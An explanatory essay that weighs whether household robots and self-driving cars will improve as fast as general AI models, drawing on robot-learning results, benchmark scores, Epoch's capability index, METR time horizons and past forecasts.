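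No one knows whether robots need that much data, either. Reading time is a poor measure of information, since a second of video from several cameras contains far more detail than four words of text. A robot that starts with a vision-language network also doesn't have to learn what a fridge is from its own recordings. Goldberg's figure is therefore good evidence that robot data is scarce, but it doesn't help much in predicting when household robots will arrive.

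People who expect faster progress point to other sources of data.

| Source | Amount available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Limited only by computing power | Inaccurate when objects touch |
| Videos of people | About 35,000 years on YouTube | No motor commands or forces |
| Robots already at work | 22 years from one company's parcel sorters | Little variety |

Simulation works well for walking, flying and backflips but is much less reliable for handling objects, which helps explain why a cheap humanoid can do cartwheels but can't wash dishes. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass, and that friction depends on tiny irregularities that are hard to measure.

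Videos of people are plentiful, but software has trouble working out the exact position of each finger in three dimensions. Goldberg doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. But researchers at Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot models get better at learning from human video as they grow and train on more varied robot data. The company's π0.7 model uses such video. If the trend continues, exact finger positions may matter less than Goldberg thinks.

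Goldberg prefers data from robots that already do useful work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. Each parcel took about seven seconds, and the task hardly changes. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable at narrow jobs, then expanding to similar ones, as Waymo did with its cars. Ambi moved from sorting parcels to stacking them. The plan is sensible, but a household robot has no equally simple job to start with. Millions of homes have robot vacuum cleaners, but these have no hands and so can't collect data on handling objects.

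### Variety matters more than hours

Chatbots improved predictably as companies added data and computing power, a pattern called a *scaling law*. Lin, Hu and colleagues looked for one in robotics in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested the resulting models in more than 15,000 real-world attempts. Performance in new places with new objects roughly followed a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. Under a power law, if going from 10 homes to 100 halved the errors, each further halving would take ten times as many homes.

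Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Four people who spread their effort over many places collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time in new surroundings. But they had to collect data separately for each of two simple tasks, and a household has hundreds of tasks.

Physical Intelligence found something similar with π0.5, which it released in April 2025 and tested in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. In a new home, the robot could put dishes in a sink or clothes in a basket. The model performed better in new homes as the researchers added training homes, and with about 100 it performed nearly as well as a model trained in the test home itself. The researchers also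 tested the effect of removing each type of data. Removing web data hurt performance most when the robot had to handle unfamiliar kinds of object, while removing data from other robots hurt it throughout.

Ai and colleagues ran a cleaner test of data variety with π0.7. They trained one version without the most varied 20% of their robot data and another without a random 20%, so that both had the same amount of data. The version that lost the varied data did much worse on new tasks. In another test, adding lower-quality demonstrations of laundry folding could make a model worse. When each recording was labeled for speed, quality and mistakes, performance kept improving as the researchers added data, because they could prompt the model for the best folding.

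These results count against the simplest version of the data-gap argument, in which progress in robotics must wait until a certain number of hours of data has been recorded. They also suggest that running the same robots in the same rooms for longer can't make up for a lack of variety. Recording in thousands of different homes is harder than copying text from the internet, because somebody has to get permission, bring a robot and keep it working.

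### Can a robot be dexterous without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are also collecting the wrong kind of data. Figure and Tesla had announced plans to train their humanoids mainly on videos of people using their hands. Brooks thinks these videos leave out touch, the sense that matters most for dexterity.

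He compares dexterity with speech recognition, image recognition and language, where neural networks succeeded by learning from large amounts of data. He argues that in each case engineers already had good ways to record the signal and prepare it for a computer. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound people need in order to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

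Touch is also very detailed. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. According to Scientific American, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had told journalists in March 2025 that the wait would be only a few years.

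The best evidence against Brooks is that robots can now do household tasks without touch sensors. π0.7 receives camera images and joint positions, and its robots have simple two-fingered grippers. Ai and colleagues report that it can make espresso, peel vegetables and fold laundry, often succeeding more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. Brooks had cited a list of 15 everyday challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson to show how far robots had to go. Within three months Physical Intelligence had trained a model to do several of them, and π0.7 can make a peanut butter sandwich and turn a shirt inside out.

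Another test compared π0.7 with ten expert operators at folding shirts using a pair of heavy industrial arms, which neither the model nor the operators had used for this task before. The model succeeded 80% of the time and the operators 80.6%. This suggests that π0.7 handles the arms about as well as a skilled person does by remote control, although that person would fold a shirt much better by hand.

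Robots can partly replace touch with sight, because a camera on the wrist shows whether the gripper is holding the cloth. Joint positions also roughly indicate force, since a gripper that stops closing has probably met something solid. Holson noted that folding clothes needs little force and a precision of only one to three centimetres. Lighting a match or feeling for a key in a bag needs much more.

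Brooks was therefore too pessimistic about how much housework robots could do with cameras alone. He may still be right that robots won't match human hands without touch, since none of these tests required human-level dexterity. The woman with numb fingertips could still light the match eventually, but she would be very slow at factory work. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks repeats a forecast that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

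### New homes, new robots and new tests

π0.7 does less well on new tasks than on familiar ones. Its success rate is typically 60% to 80% on tasks that were not deliberately included in its training, or on familiar tasks with a new robot. At 70% each, a robot would complete five such tasks in a row only 17% of the time. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't be sure which tasks are really new, because related actions may appear somewhere in such a large collection. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting other companies adapt its latest models to their own robots, which should show how well the results hold up elsewhere.

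Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, built on its general-purpose Gemini models, have similar strengths. When DeepMind introduced the first one in March 2025, it reported average scores more than twice those of other leading models on tests with unfamiliar objects, instructions and surroundings. Yet without extra training, the model could interpret a request to fold an origami fox but couldn't carry it out. For this and its other most delicate tasks, DeepMind trained the model on 2,000 to 5,000 additional demonstrations per task.

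Most of these results come from the companies that built the models. RoboArena, a project run by several universities, offers a more independent comparison. Testers at different sites give two models the same task on the same type of robot arm and record which did better, without knowing which model is which. The project then ranks the models from these results. In June 2026 the Chinese start-up Spirit AI said its model had taken first place, as Feng (2026) reported in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*. Such a ranking is hard to manipulate, but first place doesn't mean a robot is good enough for a home.

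The BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised at Stanford University, tests robots on longer chores in simulated homes. Its main score, the Q-score, gives partial credit for each completed part of a task. In 2025 the winner scored 0.26 out of 1 across 50 tasks and fully completed 12.4% of its attempts, according to the contest's *Challenge Leaderboard*. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks and supplied 20,000 demonstrations totalling 1,950 hours.

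| System | Tasks | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 0.26 | 12.4% |
| Ninth place in 2026 | 100 | 0.45 | 27.3% |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2026 | 100 | 0.64 | 45.4% |

The 2026 figures come from the teams' own runs on the public test set, while the 2025 figures come from a hidden test set, but that difference is much too small to explain the improvement. The ninth-placed team also reports in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) that the score on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371 in a year. A team from the Chinese company Huawei won the 2026 contest, according to NetEase's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026).

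Scores vary hugely from chore to chore, which the averages don't show. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), from the team that came second, reports results from three rounds of the team's own testing.

| Chore | Full success in each round |
|---|---|
| Store honey | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Make microwave popcorn | 100%, 100%, 90% |
| Chop an onion | 30%, 50%, 60% |
| Cook bacon | 10%, 30%, 10% |
| Vacuum floors | 20%, 10%, 0% |
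| Make pizza | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Small changes can make a chore much harder for a robot. In all 199 training demonstrations of the bacon task, the tray was on the same fridge shelf. In seven of the ten public test versions, it was on a shelf 41 centimetres lower. A person would barely notice the change, but a model that has learned to copy one reaching movement may have to find a different one.

Real objects are harder to handle than simulated ones. The Shanghai team also tested its basic model on 12 tabletop chores with a real robot, making 20 attempts at each. The model succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 27% for π0.5. Most of the chores were short jobs, such as putting things away, so the success rate may well be lower on longer real chores.

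### Does a better language model make a better robot?

General-factor forecasts predict that robots will improve as general AI models do. The most direct test is to replace the language model in a robot's control system and leave the rest unchanged. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports this test with three vision-language models: PaliGemma 2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Robots with larger models did not consistently perform better. The robot with Gemma 4 did well on the more orderly tasks, but only the robot with PaliGemma 2, the oldest of the three models, ever folded a shirt.

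Robot Learning Collective won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge with a version of π0.5 from which it had removed the language model. According to the team's post *BEHAVIOR Challenge 1st Place*, it identified each task to the robot with one of 50 learned codes instead of text. Understanding instructions was evidently not the main difficulty in a contest with 50 fixed chores. A household robot would need language far more, because its owner could ask for anything.

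More recent results are much better for the general-factor view. In 2026 researchers let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model without special training for the tasks, control robots directly. It ranked above all 40 publicly available robot models in RoboDojo, a test with 42 tasks, according to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*. The team that placed ninth in BEHAVIOR also used Astra for 14 chores that its own version of π0.5 did badly. Astra averaged 0.639 on them, compared with 0.108 for π0.5.

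A general model controls a robot differently from a vision-language-action model. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practises a task five times with a simulated humanoid and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. In the BEHAVIOR contest, Astra chose where the robot should move and a conventional control program calculated the arm movements, so Astra didn't need to learn motor skills from thousands of demonstrations. If this approach works in real homes, the data gap will matter much less than Goldberg's estimate suggests.

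The comparison on 14 chores exaggerates Astra's advantage, because the team chose chores on which π0.5 was weak. Across all 100 chores, the combined system scored 0.446 and π0.5 alone scored 0.392. A general model also added less when the robot's own control model was stronger. The Shanghai team's system fully completed its task in 40.6% of attempts without a reasoning model, and in 45.4% with a reasoning model and a network trained to turn that model's output into movements.

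Judging by both the failures and the successes, a better general model helps a robot more with deciding what to do than with physically doing it. Such a model can work out that the tray is on another shelf or that a grasp has failed, which older robot models often couldn't. It helps less with folding a shirt, where the robot knows the goal but has to adjust its grip as the cloth moves. Astra's main weaknesses in RoboDojo were precision and control of fast movements.

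## Do physical tasks improve along with AI's general ability?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled robots better than models built for the purpose, which fits forecasts based on a general factor of AI ability. But such forecasts usually rely on a much broader pattern, in which scores on very different tests have risen together for years. Whether self-driving cars and household robots will improve too depends on why those scores have risen together.

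### How researchers find a general factor

The idea comes from research on human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that all the tests drew partly on one underlying ability, which he called *g*. Researchers now look for a similar factor in AI by comparing models' scores across a set of tests.

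The usual method is *principal component analysis*. It takes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is called the first component, and the second accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. If there are four tests and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, the first component accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.6) / 4, or 70%, of the variation. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for only 25%. For people, the figure is typically 40% to 60% (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

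A large first component means that one number summarises the scores well, but a single ability need not cause them. Scores would also correlate if each test drew on many separate skills and the tests had enough of those skills in common. Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known measure of AI's general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that it combines 41 tests into one scale, which lets researchers compare models even after the older tests have become too easy. The index gives each model a general ability, G, and each test a difficulty, b, and a steepness, a. The expected score is:

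score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(G − b)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the test's steepness determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests, each with a difficulty of about 145. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a steepness of 0.08, a model needs about 35 extra points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steepness of 0.21, it needs about 13.

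The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in autumn 2026, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The best models have therefore gained roughly 15 points a year.

Few models have been run on all the tests, but two that have no test in common can still be compared through a third that shares tests with both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of what a complete table would hold. The researchers acknowledged that no single number can fully describe a model, but used one for simplicity. On tests with more than 40 scores, the formula still explained 81% of the variation on average, although they had fitted it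 to the same scores.

### A deep or a contingent factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis from late 2025, when the index combined 39 tests. The analysis covered the tests created in 2023 or later. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its weights on the main tests were all positive and fairly similar. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored higher on it if they did well on long computer tasks, and lower if they did well on video and very hard mathematics. A colleague who saw this pattern recognised it as a description of Anthropic's Claude models, and the five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude.

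Epoch AI also compared how different tests rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 1 means the tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. It was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. A model's rank on one test therefore typically predicts its rank on a different kind of test almost as well as it predicts its rank on a similar test.

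Epoch offers two explanations for this pattern. If the general factor is *deep*, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves them all at once. If the factor is *contingent*, the abilities are separate, but they rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Similarly, a decathlete might improve in every event because of better general fitness or because of separate coaching for each. Only better fitness would likely make the athlete a faster swimmer too, since swimming isn't one of the ten events.

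Most AI companies do not focus on driving or housework. If AI abilities improve together because they share an underlying general ability, robots should get better as chatbots do. If they improve together only because companies invest in them at the same time, robots will improve only as fast as somebody pays for recordings of movement, better robot hands and practice in real homes.

Epoch treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries is better evidence, since they would need less of it if every skill improved by itself. But it isn't conclusive, because training on one industry's tasks might also help with others. *How to game the METR plot* similarly argues that, in software,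 a well-known measure of AI progress relies on the cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks that companies train their models to do, so the trend is unlikely to hold for other work.

### Why correlated scores may not show general intelligence

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on nearly any test, so including both makes scores on different tests correlate. To measure this effect, Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five tests. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Models that are unusually good for their date on one test therefore tend to be good on the others too, and progress over time does not fully explain the general factor.

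Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when companies began selling models that reason at length before answering. The drop may be a sign of specialisation, but four models are far too few to establish that, since even random scores would often produce a large first component with so few models.

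Another objection comes from Kearns (2025), who analysed results from a public leaderboard in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and found that the dominant factor appeared to reflect model size, meaning the number of adjustable settings in the network. Bigger networks predict text better, which helps with almost any text-based test. That would explain the correlations without any ability resembling human intelligence. The correlations would also be weaker evidence about robots, because larger vision-language models did not consistently make better robot controllers when researchers swapped them into the same system.

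A high score on Epoch's index doesn't guarantee good work even in an office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave real tasks from Epoch's own work to six models, including the two at the top of the index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Office work is much closer to the index's tests than plumbing or driving is, so the index is probably an even worse guide to how well AI can do those physical tasks.

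### The tests that are missing

None of the tests with the largest weights in Epoch's two components involves a real robot or car. The closest are CadEval, in which models design three-dimensional parts, and VPCT, in which they predict what will happen in pictures of simple physical situations. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Even some computer skills, such as cybersecurity, have almost no tests in the general index. Epoch AI's staff had to add 34 cybersecurity tests to measure that skill separately, according to *Domain-specific ECI*.

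The general factor is therefore evidence only about the kinds of tasks tested. Most of them use text or images, have answers that a program can check, and let a model fail without breaking anything. The median correlation of 0.68 between different kinds of test doesn't measure how well any of them predicts success at folding a shirt.

Adding a driving test to the index wouldn't solve the problem, because a component analysis needs the same systems to take several tests. Tesla's driving software can't answer science questions, and few people would let a chatbot drive. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that highly specialised models can get low index scores even if they are very capable in their own domain, and a driving system is an extreme case. Plotting the progress of chatbots and cars on one chart wouldn't show whether one helps the other, because any two things that improve every year will correlate.

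Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software also can't show whether AI is progressing faster in one than the other, because Epoch scales both to rise at the same overall pace as its general index. They can show that a model is relatively strong in mathematics.

General models that can control robots allow a better comparison. Researchers could give 20 of them both the index's tests and a set of robot tasks, then see whether the two rankings agree. Epoch has proposed a test of this type, using an unusual skill that developers haven't trained for. A strong correlation would be good evidence for a deep factor, but it wouldn't show that any of the models was ready to work in a kitchen, because the rankings could agree perfectly even if the best model failed at the robot tasks most of the time.

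### How fast driving and software improve

METR's *time horizon* makes different kinds of work easier to compare. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths to find where it crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

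METR's own tasks are mostly software work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons in other areas from nine existing tests. When developers had published only an overall score for a test, the paper assumed that success fell with task length about as steeply as on METR's own tasks, then calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

Horizons in software, science questions and mathematics contests were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, and were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web page, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. In a sample of failures on one such test, more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place, often after a sound plan. These results are encouraging for general-factor forecasts, because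 models can evidently improve quickly even in a domain where they are clumsy.

Tesla's driver-assistance software was the exception, with a horizon that was doubling only about every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year. METR calculated this from FSD Tracker, a website that gathers reports from Tesla owners and data from tracking apps. The calculation gives equal weight to city miles, at an assumed 30 miles an hour, and highway miles, at 60. If a version of the software averages 100 miles between interventions, for example, it averages 150 minutes between them. Multiplying by the natural logarithm of 2, which assumes that interventions occur at a constant rate, gives a horizon of 104 minutes.

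The Tesla data have serious weaknesses. Volunteers supply them, and may use the software only where they expect it to work. The data also cover only one company. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate its horizon. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell how to interpret that claim.

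Hubbard counted Waymo's remote-assistance stops in California and found the same rate per mile in the second and third quarters of 2026. If the distance between stops doubled every 20 months, it would grow by about 11% in a quarter. If it doubled as fast as software horizons now do, it would grow by 78%, which would be hard to miss. The unchanged rate fits the slower pace better, but it covers only one quarter of change, and Waymo can alter the number of stops by making its cars more or less cautious.

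AI's progress on software tasks has meanwhile sped up. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled every 196 days, according to METR (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on mostly software tasks had reached up to 27 hours and were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year, while at Tesla's 2025 pace they grow by half. Not all computer work is advancing so easily, though. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

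AI also needs a far longer horizon to be useful for driving than for most software work. At an average of 40 miles an hour, a car that fails once every 1,000 miles has a horizon of about 17 hours, similar to that of a very good software model. A programmer can work productively with such a model and check its output. But a car that matches the human rate of police-recorded crashes, roughly one every 500,000 miles, has a horizon of about 8,700 hours, or a year of driving day and night. Going from the 17-hour horizon to the 8,700-hour one takes nine doublings, which would take 15 years at Tesla's pace and less than three at the pace of software models.

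The 15-year figure is only an illustration. Most interventions don't prevent a crash, so the distance between them isn't the distance between crashes. The pace could also change with a new computer, sensor or type of network. Waymo took less time, and its cars crashed less than once per 500,000 miles within seven years of its first tests with nobody in the driver's seat. The calculation mainly shows how much a forecast depends on whether driving follows its own trend or the trend in software.

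Successive doublings of an AI's time horizon may not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons are also shorter outside the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long.

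### An example that separates the two forecasts

By Epoch's formula, a model with a general ability of 150 should score 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%, on a hypothetical test of household chores with a steepness of 0.1 and a difficulty of 170.

Under the general-factor forecast, the score will follow general ability. If ability rises 15 points a year, it will gain the missing 20 points in 16 months, and the score will reach 50%.

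Suppose the domain has its own limit, set by scarce recordings or clumsy robot hands. We then replace G in the formula with the lower of general ability and this limit. If the limit is 150 today and rises by 3 points a year, the score will take nearly seven years to reach 50%, however good chatbots become.

| Time | Score if it follows general ability | Score if the domain has its own limit |
|---|---|---|
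| Two years ago | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| One year ago | 3% | 3% |
| Now | 12% | 12% |
| In six months | 22% | 14% |
| In one year | 38% | 15% |
| In 16 months | 50% | 17% |
| In three years | 92% | 25% |
| In six years and eight months | Over 99% | 50% |

The two columns are identical up to the present. A year ago general ability was 135, below the limit of 147, so the limit had no effect. Someone who looked only at past scores would see that they had followed general ability perfectly, and would have no reason to expect their growth to slow.

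Real scores are even harder to interpret, because nobody knows a new test's steepness in advance. On the original 50 chores of the BEHAVIOR contest, the best score rose from 0.26 to 0.37 in a year. The formula would produce that rise if ability grew by 15 points and the test had a steepness of about 0.035, or if a separate limit grew by only 5 points and the steepness was 0.1. A slow rise can therefore mean either that progress in the domain is slow or that the test responds weakly to ability.

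A more basic problem, raised by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no scale has points that always mean the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. Progress is a steady 15 points a year on Epoch's scale, but another scale could rank every model the same way and show progress speeding up or slowing down. Forecasts made by extending a straight line, including the 16 months in the example, therefore depend on the choice of scale.

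Waiting would eventually settle the question. After six months, the scores in the example differ by about nine percentage points, which is barely detectable in a test with 100 attempts. After a year, they differ by 22 points, which is easy to detect with 50 attempts.

Putting a better general model into a robot, as researchers have already done, is a quicker way to test whether physical tasks improve with general ability. If a limit specific to physical tasks is holding down the robot's score, the score should barely change. Results so far are mixed, with larger gains in planning than in movement, which suggests that one part of a chore can improve with general ability while another doesn't.

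A change in the pace of general progress would also help answer this question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving on Epoch's index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. If physical skills depend mainly on general ability, robots that use the new models should also have started improving faster. But robot companies greatly increased their data collection over roughly the same period, so either could explain faster progress. A cleaner test would need a robot maker to upgrade its general model every few months, change nothing else, and publish the scores each time.

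## How much the missed forecasts prove

Forecasters predicted driverless cars by about 2020, software that beat radiologists by 2021 and humanoid helpers by 2025, and they were wrong each time. People who doubt that robots will soon follow chatbots often cite these misses, but the misses may not prove that nobody should use AI's general progress to predict its progress in physical or safety-critical work.

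Much of the record is weak evidence about general-factor forecasts, because Baidu, Ford and GM announced business targets and hardly argued from AI at all. The clearest tests are Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Musk's about cars and humanoid robots. Even these prove less than they seem to, because the three cases overlap, people choose which quotations to repeat, executives had money at stake, and the AI of 2016 was narrow.

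### Three misses or one

One view is that AI masters physical and safety-critical tasks within a few years of a jump in its general ability. If so, a forecast of early success might have a 30% chance of being wrong. Another view is that each domain has its own obstacles, in which case the chance might be 80%. One failed forecast is then 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely under the second view as under the first.

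If the three misses are independent, their ratios multiply, and together they favour the bottleneck view by 19 to 1. But if a single cause decided all three outcomes, the second and third misses add no evidence, and the ratio stays at 2.7 to 1.

The cases do share causes. All three forecasts drew on excitement about deep learning, and all three ran into rare failures that good average results had hidden. Musk made two of the forecasts, and his case for the Optimus robot rested on Tesla's driving software. But each field also had its own obstacles, such as Medicare's payment rules in radiology and the difficulty of building capable hands for household robots.

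If there is a 50% chance that one cause decided all three outcomes and a 50% chance that the outcomes were independent, the probability of three misses is about 0.16 on the short-lag view and 0.66 on the bottleneck view, a ratio of about 4 to 1 in favor of the bottleneck view.

| Assumption about the three misses | Odds for the bottleneck view | Belief in it, for someone who began undecided |
|---|---|---|
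| Independent | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Even chance of one shared cause | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One shared cause | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |

The values 0.3 and 0.8 are only illustrations, but the table shows that even a moderate suspicion of a shared cause removes most of the evidence that the second and third cases seemed to add.

### Famous forecasts are a poor sample

The calculation also assumes that whoever picked the forecasts didn't know how they would turn out. If someone collects only failed forecasts, every one is a miss whichever view is true, and the ratio falls to 1 to 1.

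Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that humanoids will soon be dexterous, regularly reprints a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made by 2017. He reports that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 has come true. He presents the list as a reminder of how strong the hype was, and it can't show how often ordinary forecasts failed.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades "the loudest public predictions" about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hinton's forecast is among the four misses. The other three didn't involve physical machines or medicine. They were that, by the end of 2025, AI would write 90% of code, AI agents would join the workforce, and AI would be smarter than any human. Loud forecasts tend to be extreme, and extreme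 forecasts often fail in any field.

Sceptics' failed predictions would be just as easy to list. Luu does this for Ed Zitron, a widely quoted critic of the AI industry, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% the next year. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) suggests why such lists are rarer. When AI does something that a sceptic had ruled out, the sceptic often insists that nobody ever denied it and names a new feat as the real test.

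Selective memory can't account for the whole record, because some of the evidence doesn't depend on which quotations people remember. General household robots are not in ordinary use, and Ford and GM spent billions of dollars on plans they later dropped. But a fair estimate of how often such forecasts fail requires forecasts collected before the outcome was known.

### What executives stood to gain

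A company raising money may name an early date whatever its engineers believe, in which case its misses are weak evidence about AI. If such forecasts miss 80% of the time on the short-lag view and 95% of the time on the bottleneck view, each miss favours the bottleneck view by only about 1.2 to 1, and three independent misses favour it by about 1.7 to 1.

Hinton wasn't selling radiology software, so this objection hardly applies to his forecast. As for the other forecasters, the heads of AI companies have at least as much money at stake when they forecast progress in software, yet Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that they were only a little too optimistic. What they expected within six months generally took between six and 18. By contrast, Musk said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away, and private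 Teslas still need a supervising driver 11 years later.

Executives exaggerated in both fields, but much more about cars. The comparison is rough because Todd looks back over only 18 months, which is too short for any forecast to turn out ten years late. It is still a reason to think that money explains only part of the misses.

### The AI of 2016 was narrow

AlphaGo could only play Go, and the ImageNet winners could only label photographs. General-factor forecasts require a level of ability that AI may not have reached until 2025 or 2026. If so, the earlier misses are what those forecasts imply. The failure of Hinton's prediction and Musk's early ones shows that success at vision and Go did not soon carry over to hospitals and streets, but it doesn't show what a model such as GPT-6 Astra would do.

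This is the best of the four objections, but someone who never names the required level of ability can use it to excuse every miss, including the next one. In 2016 Musk thought AI was already good enough to make driving basically a solved problem. The old misses are therefore better evidence about forecasters than about today's models. They suggest people tend to believe AI has passed the necessary level well before it has.

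Some misses are more recent. General models were already in wide use by April 2024, when Musk forecast that Tesla would be selling Optimus to outsiders by the end of 2025. In January 2026, with much stronger models available, Jensen Huang expected humanoids to match human ability within the year. These two forecasts come closer to testing the short-lag view, though even the models of early 2026 were well behind those released later that year.

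### What AI researchers expected

Surveys avoid two of these problems. The organisers write down the questions before anyone knows the answers, and most respondents have no product to launch. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, 82% of them in universities. They asked when AI would be able to reach each of 32 milestones, and 24 to 52 people answered each question. The table shows the dates by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of success.

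| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Early 2022 | Not yet shown |
| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | Late 2024 | Not yet shown |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2028 | Nearly there |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | About 2021 |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | Early 2026 | About 2023 |
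| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US student mathematics contest | 2050 | By 2026 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2059 | 2026 |

The running milestone is close because, in April 2026, a humanoid robot built by the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, several minutes faster than the human record. At that pace it would beat the best runners over 5 kilometres. The last row slightly overstates AI's progress, since the question also required the machine to come up with the theorems itself.

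Researchers in a later survey also got the order of physical and intellectual work wrong. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers similar questions in the autumn of 2023. The researchers expected it to take 17 years, until about 2040, before a robot could wire a new house, 22 years before AI could produce publishable theorems, and 27 before it could solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

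AI solved its first Millennium problem in September 2026, less than three years later, and robots still can't wire a house. Researchers had, if anything, become more cautious between the survey and the solution. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median answer to the same question was about 2054. Erdil's rough rule from 2024, that AI would master abstract mathematics early and the work of plumbers and mechanics late, has done better so far than the combined judgement of thousands of specialists.

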